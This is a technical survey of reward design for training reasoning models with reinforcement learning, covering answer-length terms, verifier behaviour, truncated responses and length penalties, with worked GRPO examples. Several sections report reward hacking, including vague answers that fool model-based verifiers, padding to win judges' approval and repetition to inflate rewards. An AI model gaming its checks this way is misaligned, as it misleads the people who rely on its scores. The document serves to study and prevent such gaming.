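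The starting conditions may explain the difference. Che and colleagues chose questions on which answering everything loses points, whereas the MATH model trained without a penalty was right 88.6% of the time, so answering everything would gain points on average up to a penalty of about 7.8. An abstention reward therefore looks reasonably safe when the starting model's accuracy is well above λ/(1 + λ). Below that threshold, a smaller initial penalty or a separate confidence report is safer.

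## Comparing the length of the answer with the length of the reference

General-Reasoner, the scheme that gives −0.5 when it finds no answer, also varies the reward for correct answers. An answer that passes verification earns less the more its length differs from that of the reference answer:

R = 1 − 0.05 × min(10, |reference length − answer length|)

The reward for a correct answer falls by 0.05 for each unit of difference in length, up to ten units, so it stays between 0.5 and 1. A wrong answer presumably gets 0, so the length penalty can never make a wrong answer's reward higher than a correct one's.

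### How General-Reasoner reaches its verdict

Ma and colleagues trained their models on about 230,000 questions from the web, in fields from physics to finance, whose answers come in many forms. Fixed rules extract the model's answer from a box or from a phrase such as "the solution is:". A 1.5-billion-parameter language model is then given the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and is told not to solve the question again. It writes a short comparison and ends with a yes or a no. The team had fine-tuned this model on answers that Gemini 2.0 generated and marked.

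Of 50,000 sampled answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, this model-based verifier accepted 78.7%, while a rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2%. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained for 120 steps with the model-based verifier scored 60.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 58.1 for one trained with the rule-based verifier. The sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so it can't be used to measure how often the model-based verifier accepts wrong answers. A length term might reduce the reward that a policy gets from those errors.

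### Which length the formula counts

Ma and colleagues describe the term as a way to discourage excessively long generations. It can't do this if it measures the whole response. Responses grew from about 700 to 1,000 tokens on average during training, while the reference answers are short, so nearly every correct response would exceed the ten-unit limit and earn the same 0.5. The term would only halve the gap between correct and wrong answers, which doubles the relative weight of the −0.5 for a parse failure.

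The term can distinguish between correct responses only if it measures the extracted answer. It then puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, and can't take credit for the fairly short responses that the team reports. (Penalties on the length of the reasoning are a separate design.)

The paper does not specify whether the formula counts tokens or characters. The table applies it to four of the paper's examples, counting characters. All four answers are correct.

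| Reference answer | Extracted answer | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/y = −x² + Cx | y = 1/(Cx − x²) | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m | 2 | 0.90 |
| A line, written as x = 4 + 8t and similar equations for y and z | The same three expressions without "x =", "y =" and "z =" | 12 | 0.50 |
| 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A 98-character sentence with both pressures | 78 | 0.50 |

The reward has little to do with how much the answers differ. Rearranging a whole equation lowers the reward by 0.05, while leaving out three labels lowers it by 0.50. The sentence in the last row is more informative than the reference answer because it specifies which pressure belongs to which substance, yet it loses half its reward. The reward also depends on how length is counted. Removing the spaces, or counting words instead of characters, would cut the difference in the third row to six and raise the reward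 to 0.70.

### Vague answers that pass

The best argument for such a term is that a language model used as a verifier can accept answers that only sound right. In *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describes pilot experiments on models that answer questions about images. After more than 500 training iterations, the policy had learned to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity problem with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some model-based verifiers gave these answers high rewards.

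A weak verifier can also harm training on questions that have a better one. In another run, the team carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics but not the verifiers for two other groups of image questions. The policy learned to exploit the weak verifiers. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising and the scores on related benchmarks dropped sharply.

General-Reasoner's formula would lower the reward for the vague answer to the counting problem. If the reference answer is "7", the vague answer is 32 characters longer and gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. A policy that counts correctly with probability p gets an average reward of p by giving a number, so giving a number is better once p exceeds 0.5. Without the length term, the vague answer would be better unless the policy always counted correctly. Even with the term, the vague answer still gets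 more reward on hard questions, where p is low.

The length penalty misses nonsense that is as short as the reference answer. The single "{" that Huang and colleagues' verifier wrongly accepted is exactly as long as a reference answer of "7", so it would earn the full reward.

### Answers that grow during training

A policy can also gain reward by writing longer answers when a language model scores their quality. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025; not the *SimpleRL-Zoo* team) trained models on a mixture of checkable questions and open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the open-ended answers from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the answers to these requests grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

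The team added two penalties for open-ended requests, each of which reaches about −1:

- The first compares the answer with the reasoning. It is 0 as long as the answer is at most 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, then falls in a straight line to −1 at 2,048 tokens longer.
- The second looks at the answer alone. It is 0 up to 1,024 tokens, then −0.00025 per token of the whole answer up to 4,096 tokens, and −1 beyond that.

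The reward includes twice the sum of the two penalties. For example, a 2,000-token answer after 600 tokens of reasoning gets −0.58 from the first penalty and −0.50 from the second, so the reward falls by 2.16. With 1,600 tokens of reasoning, the first penalty would disappear and the reward would fall by only 1. The policy can reduce its penalty by reasoning for longer, as the team intended, but the formula does not measure whether the extra reasoning is useful.

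With the penalties, reasoning and answers grew together and the answers stayed shorter. The comparison covers only lengths, so it doesn't show whether the answers improved. The penalties alone were not enough to control length. In a run that used them on open-ended requests only, both the reasoning and the answers grew sharply after about 50 steps, and the Tencent team stopped the run at around step 150.

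Longer answers alone do not prove that a policy is padding. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the average response grew from about 1,900 tokens to about 4,900 on legal questions and from about 2,400 to about 4,900 on financial questions, whichever verifier the training used. The paper leaves open whether the added length was useful detail, the effect of a reward that favors long text, or exploitation.

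### A score with and without length control

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent improvement can come with extra length. They trained models to write step-by-step instructions, such as how to glaze nuts in a slow cooker. A language model compared each set of instructions with a reference and checked for any failure that would prevent success, for instance a missing cooking time. A second reward kept the instructions close to the reference length by decaying exponentially outside a tolerance band around it.

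The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Training | Instructions without a critical failure | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| With the length reward | 43.5% | 98 tokens |
| Without the length reward | 54.4% | 130 tokens |

The references averaged 97 tokens. Without the length reward, the three models wrote answers 1.34 to 1.53 times as long as the references. Chang and colleagues attribute the models' larger gains to length gaming.

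Another of their analyses supports this explanation. Across seven models, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with about 1.5% higher odds of passing. The 4-billion-parameter model's outputs were about 33 points longer without the length reward. At that rate, the extra length would multiply the odds of passing by 1.63, raising a score of 43.5% to roughly 56%. Length could therefore account for the whole difference between the two runs.

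This is a correlation, and longer instructions can be better, since missing times and quantities count as failures. But Chang and colleagues also found that making instructions wordier, while trying not to add information, could raise their scores. The models trained with the length reward still showed gains when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them.

The experiment is good evidence for controlling length when a language model judges text of about a hundred tokens. It is weaker evidence for doing so with General-Reasoner's short answers, where two equally good notations may differ by a few characters. Ma and colleagues report no run without their length-difference term, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

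### When a correct answer counts against the policy

The length penalty can make GRPO discourage a correct answer. This happens whenever the answer's reward is below the group's average, which becomes more likely as the policy improves. Suppose five of eight answers are correct, match the reference in length and earn 1. Another is correct but earns 0.5 because it is written in a form whose length differs from the reference's, and the two wrong answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.69. The five answers get an advantage of +0.73, the correct answer in another form gets −0.44, and the wrong ones get −1.60.

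When all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and GRPO magnifies this difference as it does any other small gap. If seven answers are "4.9 J" and one is "4.9 N·m", the longer answer gets an advantage of −2.65, although its reward is only 0.1 lower.

Some of this problem is temporary, because a policy can learn to put its explanation before the box and only the result inside it. But it can't learn to match reference answers that follow no consistent style. The policy isn't given the reference answer, so it can't reliably predict whether a particular website wrote "x =" in front of an expression.

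### One-sided penalties, tolerance bands and caps

Three alternatives can keep some of the protection with smaller drawbacks. A one-sided penalty applies only to answers longer than the reference. A tolerance band leaves small differences in either direction unpenalized. A hard cap gives full reward to answers up to a length limit and none to longer ones. The table applies an example of each to answers from this section, assuming the verifier accepts all of them. The first two examples keep General-Reasoner's rate of 0.05 per character and its maximum of 0.5.

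| Answer | General-Reasoner | One-sided | Band of 15 characters | Cap at 25 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4.9 N·m" for "4.9 J" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Line without its labels | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both pressures in a sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vague answer for "7" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "{" for "7" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-sided penalty and the band both restore the full reward for the line. None of the rules separates the correct sentence from the vague answer. The correct sentence exceeds its reference by more characters than the vague answer does, so any cap on extra characters that rejects the vague answer also rejects the correct sentence. The collapse under *PrAg-PO*'s character limit suggests that a hard cap is also risky early in training, when the policy may not yet write short answers.

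There is a good case for penalizing only excess length. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that proposes search queries, warns that a policy rewarded for approaching an exact length can pad its output with repetition. The warning is about reasoning, but it applies equally to answers, since lengthening a correct short answer to match the reference adds nothing.

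For longer answers, a lower limit can be useful too. In one run in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a small model's answers to health questions shrank from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 steps, and its scores fell below where they were before training. A penalty only on excess length would not have discouraged this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, but grew without limit when the team rewarded the reasoning and removed the length penalty. A band like Chang and colleagues' discourages both shrinking and growth.

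It is often better to measure length in units other than characters. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions in a recording. Its accuracy measure ignored synonyms, so the policy listed many emotion words to raise its chance of a match. The team multiplied the accuracy reward by a penalty based on the number of emotion words in the answer and in the reference, and proposed three versions that differ in strictness. This penalty directly measures what the policy was inflating, and changes in spelling or punctuation don't affect it.

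Comparing the texts is stricter than comparing their lengths. For reading text in images, the GLM-V Team divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from 1. This suits a task in which the exact characters matter, but it would give the answer "4.9 N·m" only 0.57 when the reference is "4.9 J".

For short answers, it is probably safest to apply a length term only when rules fail and only a language model accepts the answer. Answers that the rules can match would then earn the full reward in any notation, and the rest would be subject to a one-sided penalty with a small allowance. None of these experiments tests that arrangement. The verifier would still have to reject answers such as "{", whatever their length.

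## Responses cut off at the token limit

A length term on the answer doesn't apply to the reasoning, but training runs also limit the length of the whole response, because long responses take time and memory to generate. When a response reaches the limit, the program stops generating it, usually before the policy has written an answer. The verifier then has no answer to parse, so truncation is a parse failure. If the designer scores that failure as wrong, the limit also acts as a severe length penalty, because a policy that needed one more sentence loses the entire reward, however good its reasoning was.

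A designer can introduce this penalty by accident. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens to save computation, and about a tenth of responses hit it at the start of training. That share fell as the policy adapted, and the paper acknowledges the limit may have selected against long reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) chose a limit of about 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of responses would exceed it at the start of training.

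### Finishing more often or answering better

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) splits the training reward into two factors. If truncated responses earn 0, then

training accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

Suppose 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, for an average reward of 0.42. The policy can raise this to 0.56 by stopping sooner, so that 80% of responses finish at the same accuracy, or by raising the accuracy of finished responses to 93%. Stopping sooner is probably easier to learn than answering more accurately.

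The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of 8K (about 8,000) tokens, which cut off roughly 40% of responses at first. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because the model finished more of its responses, but the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. Part of that fall may be an averaging effect, because the model was starting to finish responses to harder questions that had previously been cut off. After step 100, the accuracy of finished responses began to improve too.

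### Four treatments

A designer can treat a truncated response in four ways:

- Score it as wrong.
- Give it a lower reward than a wrong answer.
- Leave it out of the update by setting its advantage to zero, which researchers call overlong filtering or masking.
- Lower the reward gradually as a response nears the limit.

The table applies them to a group of two correct, three wrong and three truncated responses. The last row uses the *DAPO* formula, explained below, and assumes the finished responses are short enough to avoid its penalty.

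| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong (0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Scored below wrong (−1) | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| Left out before averaging | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Left out after averaging | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Gradual penalty | +1.61 | −0.11 | −0.96 |

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, used the second treatment, giving rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong response. In preliminary experiments, about 10% of their model's outputs repeated themselves until they were abnormally long, which they considered a worse failure than a wrong answer. *Tülu 3* had used rewards in the same ratio.

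As with a parse-failure penalty, the −1 can reinforce wrong answers, which get +0.16 in the table. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues clipped the advantages so that a wrong answer never gets more than 0 and a correct one always gets a positive value. With clipping, the update no longer reinforces the three wrong answers, but it doesn't discourage them either, as it would without the −1. Their full method cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model from 7,591 to 4,656 tokens and raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 71.1%. The method also includes a length penalty on correct answers and smaller updates for redundant reasoning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the −1.

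### DAPO's filter and gradual penalty

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*DAPO*, 2025) argue that penalizing truncated responses adds noise to the reward, because sound reasoning can be penalized just for being too long. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, and measured its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Leaving out truncated responses made training more stable and raised the score to 36%.

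A six-point difference is about two of the 30 questions, but the team averaged over 32 attempts at each. This is good evidence that the penalty did harm in this run, though "noise" may be only part of the reason. The wrongly applied penalties always fall on long responses, so they also push the policy towards shorter reasoning. Filtering removes both that pressure and the inconsistency.

The team then proposed a gradual penalty, which it added to the correctness reward:

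- R_length = 0 if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- R_length = ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- R_length = −1 if |y| > L_max

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, L_max is the maximum length, and L_cache is the width of the zone just below L_max in which the penalty grows. The team set L_max to 20,480 and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone, so its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. Its total reward is 0.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong.

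With a hard limit alone, a correct response that finishes one token early gets the same reward as one that finishes thousands of tokens early, so the policy gets no signal that its responses are too long until one is cut off. The gradual penalty subtracts about 0.024 for every hundred tokens in the zone. Correct answers still rank above wrong ones, because even a correct answer at the very end of the zone scores 0. A response that reaches the limit without an answer scores −2, one point below a short wrong answer. Relative to the gap between correct and wrong, that one-point difference is half the strength of Tan and colleagues' penalty. The next section covers penalties that apply well below the limit.

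Adding the gradual penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The team added its techniques one at a time, so each gain might have been different if the order had changed. The penalty is now a built-in option in verl, a widely used training library, as Ding documents in *Reward Loop*.

### When leaving responses out helps

Gupta and Joshi state in their survey that filtering out truncated responses helps at short limits but not at long ones. The evidence comes from *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, in which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage they compared filtering with giving truncated responses a negative reward.

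Filtering clearly helped at 8K, where the limit cut off about 30% of responses at first. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it did worse:

| Test, with up to 32K tokens | Truncated responses left out | Truncated responses penalized |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 |

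The AIME differences are small. The team reports a standard deviation of 0.7 for its AIME 2024 scores, so a gap of 1.2 could be chance. But the penalized model was ahead on all four tests, and it stayed ahead when the team allowed 64K tokens. Liu, Yang and colleagues say the penalty taught it to reason more concisely.

Besides the change in limit, the model had also had more training by the later stages, and the questions were harder. Whether a penalty helps plausibly depends on why responses hit the limit. At 8K, many of them are sound attempts that need more tokens, and punishing them is a mistake. At 32K, more of them may be repeating themselves without making progress.

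The Skywork team tried both versions of filtering in the table of treatments and found no lasting benefit, even at 8K. When it left truncated responses out before averaging, finished responses became more accurate, but the share of truncated responses kept rising and overall accuracy fell. The team called this a form of reward hacking. The table suggests a possible cause. A wrong answer gets −0.82 and an unfinished response gets 0, so on a question it can't solve, the policy does better by running into the limit. Leaving truncated responses out after averaging had a milder effect. With 32K tokens at test time, all the models reached the same accuracy, so the team chose to score truncated responses as wrong, which gave shorter responses.

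Other results are just as mixed. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) excluded truncated responses because they may not reflect poor reasoning. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that filtering out truncated responses improved accuracy on tasks needing short or medium reasoning but helped little on tasks needing very long reasoning. Filtering made responses longer with a 20K limit and shorter with an 8K limit, whereas the Skywork team found that filtering at 8K counteracted shortening.

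Some designs filter out only some of the truncated responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of programming models, filters out a truncated response, sparing it the penalty, only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a check that catches simple loops. Of the responses that pass, it filters out only a set proportion. Raising that proportion brought faster early gains but a lower peak, and 30% was enough to make responses grow about as fast as they did with complete filtering. *DUET* (2026) argues that dropping unfinished responses removes the hardest questions and biases training towards those the policy already solves. Its method stops most responses that have gone unusually long without an answer, but lets a random few continue and gives those more weight in the update.

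### Using a tight limit on purpose

If scoring truncated responses as wrong makes a policy write less, a designer who wants shorter reasoning can lower the limit. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with models that already reasoned at length. Its reward is 1 if the verifier finds a correct answer within the first L tokens and 0 otherwise. The prompt also includes the value of L.

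A limit far below the model's usual length would truncate nearly everything, so the team lowered it in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each round it tested the saved versions of the model on older AIME questions, discarded any whose accuracy had dropped by more than 10% of the original figure, and continued from the one with the shortest responses. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with up to 32,768 tokens allowed at test time:

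| Model | Before | Trained directly at 2,000 | Lowered in rounds to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

Lowering the limit in rounds helped the two small models but not QwQ-32B. Only the first model kept its accuracy, and it was also the only one not already trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary gains from training may have offset any accuracy loss from the short limit.

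The models still exceeded 2,000 tokens when they had room. The first one averaged 5,631 on AIME 2024, down from 15,484. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that it can still think at length about hard problems. It also means that a training limit doesn't guarantee short responses in use. (What such pruning removes from the chain of thought is a question for the section on monitoring.)

Training under a tight limit can also improve a model's later results under a looser one. In the *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* experiments, the 8K stage lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model then reached 56.7% at 16K. A model that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. Starting with a loose limit can be wasteful. Tang and colleagues found that a 32K limit produced responses nearly twice as long as a 16K limit did, with little extra reward.

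### Is truncation too crude?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame the training algorithm when truncation lowers accuracy. Truncation itself seems a natural explanation, because it ignores how far over the limit a response would have run and how hard the question was. But they kept the simplest reward, with 0 for anything over the limit, and identified three problems in how GRPO learns from it.

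**Distorted advantages.** Early in training, truncation gives many sound attempts a reward of 0, and the team argues that dividing by each group's standard deviation then distorts the advantages. The average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit to 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit. This is weak support, because GRPO's division gives every group with mixed rewards a variance of 1 and every group with identical rewards a variance of 0. If the team measured advantages after the division, its figures are just the share of groups with mixed rewards. The training runs are better evidence. Subtracting each group's mean but dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation gave about 3 points more accuracy on AIME 2024 at a similar length.

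The policy's responses became too uniform for it to discover new ways of reasoning. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once an update has increased it by a set proportion, here 20%. The tokens that reached this ceiling were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of thought, so the team raised the ceiling to 28%.

Too few groups of responses were useful for training. At the start, nearly half of the questions had no rewarded response among 16, mostly because every response was too long. Later, about 40% had only correct responses, and these easy questions drew the policy towards responses of about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. The team discarded both kinds of group and sampled new questions until the batch was full, as DAPO does. Response length then fell at first, but rose again as the policy learned to use the available tokens.

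*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls the case where every response is truncated "reward starvation". Its remedy is different: it puts several problems in one prompt under a shared token limit and averages correctness over all of them. Two truncated responses can then earn different rewards if one contains more correct answers. The method reduced the tokens generated per training step by about 80%.

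With all three remedies, the DLER team obtained these results over five mathematics benchmarks (the averages of accuracy weight each benchmark equally):

| Starting model | Training limit | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 4,000 | 51.7% → 56.7% | 29.8% → 34.4% | 10,499 → 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 4,000 | 68.0% → 69.7% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 7,747 → 2,405 |
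| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6,000 | 73.4% → 73.4% | 66.4% → 63.5% | 5,996 → 2,735 |

The team attributes the third model's loss on AIME to public training data that was too easy for it. They scaled the largest quarter of the weight changes down to 70% and added only those to the original model, which brought the AIME score back to 66.7% with responses of 3,237 tokens.

When the team combined its recipe with more elaborate length penalties, the penalties traded accuracy against length, but none improved on truncation in both. Truncation also takes less compute, since generation stops at the limit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adopted the same reward for a similar reason, to keep a complicated reward from interfering with its study of the training method.

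The experiments support the claim that better optimisation recovers the accuracy a model started with, but they don't show that a tight limit has no downside. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that an earlier model, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model as DLER but with token limits that rose in stages, reached 69.0% on AIME 2024, against 55.6% for DLER. The two used different data and training schedules, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a 4,000-token limit prevents much of the accuracy gain that reinforcement learning can produce.

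With 16 responses per AIME question, the original 7-billion-parameter model found at least one correct answer for 83.3% of the questions, and the DLER version did so for 75.2%. Because its responses are shorter, the DLER version could match the original by writing 256 of them in 85 seconds, while the original took 221 seconds to write 16. This saves time in practice only if something can pick out the correct answer from the 256 responses.

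### What to log

Developers should log the share of truncated responses separately from the average length of the other responses, as in the *SimpleRL-Zoo* experiments. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens, 40% of responses reach it, and the rest average 4,000, for an overall average of 5,600. If the truncated share drops to 10%, the overall average falls to 4,400 even if the finished responses still average 4,000.

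The log should also include the accuracy of finished responses, which shows whether a rising reward comes from better answers or only from finishing more often. If the truncated share rises under filtering, the policy may be learning not to finish. Other useful checks are counting the groups in which every response is truncated and examining a sample of truncated responses for repetition. A penalty is appropriate if most of the sample are loops, but if most are coherent, the limit is probably too low.

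Accuracy should be measured at several limits, including one well above the training limit. A developer can generate long responses just once, cut them at 4K, 8K, 16K and 32K tokens, and score each version. In the Skywork team's measurements with a 32K limit, the model's average response had dropped from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens after the 8K training stage, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 was about the same. Anyone testing only at 8K would have seen a large improvement, but couldn't have told that the model had learned to write shorter responses rather than to solve more problems.

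## Rewarding shorter reasoning: formulas, worked groups and costs

With only a token limit, all correct responses that fit earn the same reward, regardless of length. A length penalty on the whole response gives shorter correct responses a higher reward. Developers add such penalties mainly to save time and computing costs, but also because responses can keep growing during training without getting better.

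### Growth on questions already solved

Tang and colleagues found that responses to simple questions that their policy answered correctly on its first attempt kept getting longer throughout training, even though there was no accuracy left to gain. They call this length inertia and attribute it to the training formula of their first stage, which gives longer responses more weight because it doesn't divide by their length. In a comparison on their smaller model, dividing by length kept responses from growing.

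They addressed this without a length penalty. For each question, they took the shortest correct response, had the model remove whatever it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened responses. They then resumed reinforcement learning with the formula that divides by length. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and to 92.5% after the further training. Length inertia is therefore a reason to check the training formula before adding a penalty.

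Growth in response length can also reduce accuracy, which is a stronger reason for a penalty. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models that already reasoned at length, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no length term. Responses grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token window, and accuracy then declined, at some points to nearly zero. The share of overlong responses eventually levelled off because truncation reduced the policy's rewards, but accuracy had already fallen. For the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, a reward that depends on length (the cosine schedule below) kept both length and accuracy steadier and improved benchmark scores.

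### The main formulas

In these formulas, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the response, and L_max is the token limit. The designer chooses the coefficients λ, γ, w and α.

- A deduction per token: R = c − λL
- The same deduction for correct responses only: R = c(1 − γL)
- A comparison within the group: R = c + wB, where B = 0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest)
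- A target length T stated in the prompt: R = c − α|L − T|
- A cosine schedule: R = r_L + ½(r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))
- A direction d chosen for each question: R = c + d·L / L_max

Su and Cardie (2025) study the first formula in *Thinking Fast and Right*, and Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) study the second in *Think Dense, Not Long*. If the length penalty applies only to correct responses, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so the policy gains nothing by making wrong answers shorter. But γ has to be small enough that the longest correct response still scores above 0. At γ = 0.0001, a correct response of more than 10,000 tokens would score below a wrong one.

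The third formula comes from *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025). The shortest response in the group gets a bonus B of 0.5, the longest gets −0.5, and the others fall in between in proportion to their length. A wrong response gets B only when B is negative and otherwise gets 0, so it gains nothing for being short. If all the lengths are equal, B is 0. The team adds this term only after a period of training without it, because it can slow learning at the start.

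L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, states a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward as the response's length moves away from the target. A second version, L1-Max, penalizes only responses that exceed the target. Su and Cardie point out that both versions teach the policy to keep to a given length, not to be as short as possible. Accuracy can drop sharply. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter model. Average length over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 8,283 tokens to about 3,260, and average accuracy fell from 64.2% to 59.0%. The version that aims at an exact length lost 8.8 points on AIME 2024 but only 1.1 on the easier MATH-500.

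The cosine schedule of Yeo and colleagues changes the reward smoothly from r_0 at length zero to r_L at the length limit, with separate values for correct and wrong responses. The reward for a correct response falls with length, while the penalty for a wrong one shrinks, to encourage longer attempts at questions the policy is getting wrong. A response that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty instead. Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens, and the reward goes from 1 to 0.5 for correct responses and from −1 to −0.5 for wrong ones. A correct response then gets 0.93 at 4,000 tokens and 0.57 at 12,000, while a wrong one gets −0.93 and −0.57.

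The last and newest formula is from CARE, a method that He, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the *FrameThinker* team) introduce in *To Think or Not to Think*. CARE sorts the responses to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The value of d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, so that longer responses get less reward, +1 if the longer half is more accurate, so that they get more, and 0 if the halves tie. Because L never exceeds L_max, no wrong response can outscore a correct one, whether d is −1 or +1.

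### When more thinking pays

Suppose the policy solves a question with probability p(L) when it writes L tokens. Under the plain deduction its average reward is p(L) − λL, so going from L₁ to L₂ tokens pays when

p(L₂) − p(L₁) > λ(L₂ − L₁)

With λ = 0.0001, 2,000 extra tokens must raise the chance of success by 0.2. If only correct responses pay, the average reward is p(L)(1 − γL), and the condition becomes

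p(L₂) / p(L₁) > (1 − γL₁) / (1 − γL₂)

If the length grows from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens at γ = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.8 / 0.6, so the chance of success must rise by a third.

| Chance of success at 2,000 tokens | Needed at 4,000 if every response pays | Needed at 4,000 if only correct ones pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
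| 0.90 | impossible | impossible |

The second rule leaves much more room for long reasoning on hard questions. Under the first rule, a policy with the 6% chance in the top row would earn more reward on average by giving up immediately.

Real gains from extra tokens can be far smaller than 0.2 per 2,000. In their last stage, Tang and colleagues trained one model to reason at three depths, which the user selects through the system prompt. The settings averaged 2,353, 8,085 and 20,817 tokens and scored 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4% on AIME 2026. If the token averages hold for that test, the first step up raises the reward only when λ is below about 0.00004, and the second only when λ is below about 0.0000005. On HMMT February 2026, where the model scored lower, the second step gained 4.3 points and would raise the reward for λ up to about 0.000003. With λ at 0.000001, the deepest setting would therefore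 earn the highest reward on HMMT, and the middle setting would earn the highest on AIME.

The cosine schedule can reward extra length that doesn't improve accuracy. With the example values above, the average reward is 2p − 1 times the reward for a correct response. If p is below 0.5, the average is negative and rises towards zero as the response grows. If p stays at 0.3, going from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens raises the average from −0.37 to −0.23.

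Yeo and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation. After enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, and it wrote "alternatively", a sign of trying another approach, less often. They added a penalty for repeated phrases, which worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than to the whole response. They also found that responses grew longer as the reward for a correct answer shrank relative to the reward for a wrong one. They suggest that the policy learns to become more confident in an answer before it stops.

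### Four correct responses

These conditions concern average reward, but GRPO updates the model using advantages. In a group of four correct responses of 500, 600, 700 and 1,200 tokens, the mean length is 750 tokens and the standard deviation is 269.

| Length | Reward at 0.0001 per token | GRPO advantage | Bonus B in *Kimi k1.5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | +0.93 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 0.94 | +0.56 | 0.36 |
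| 700 | 0.93 | +0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 | 0.88 | −1.67 | −0.50 |

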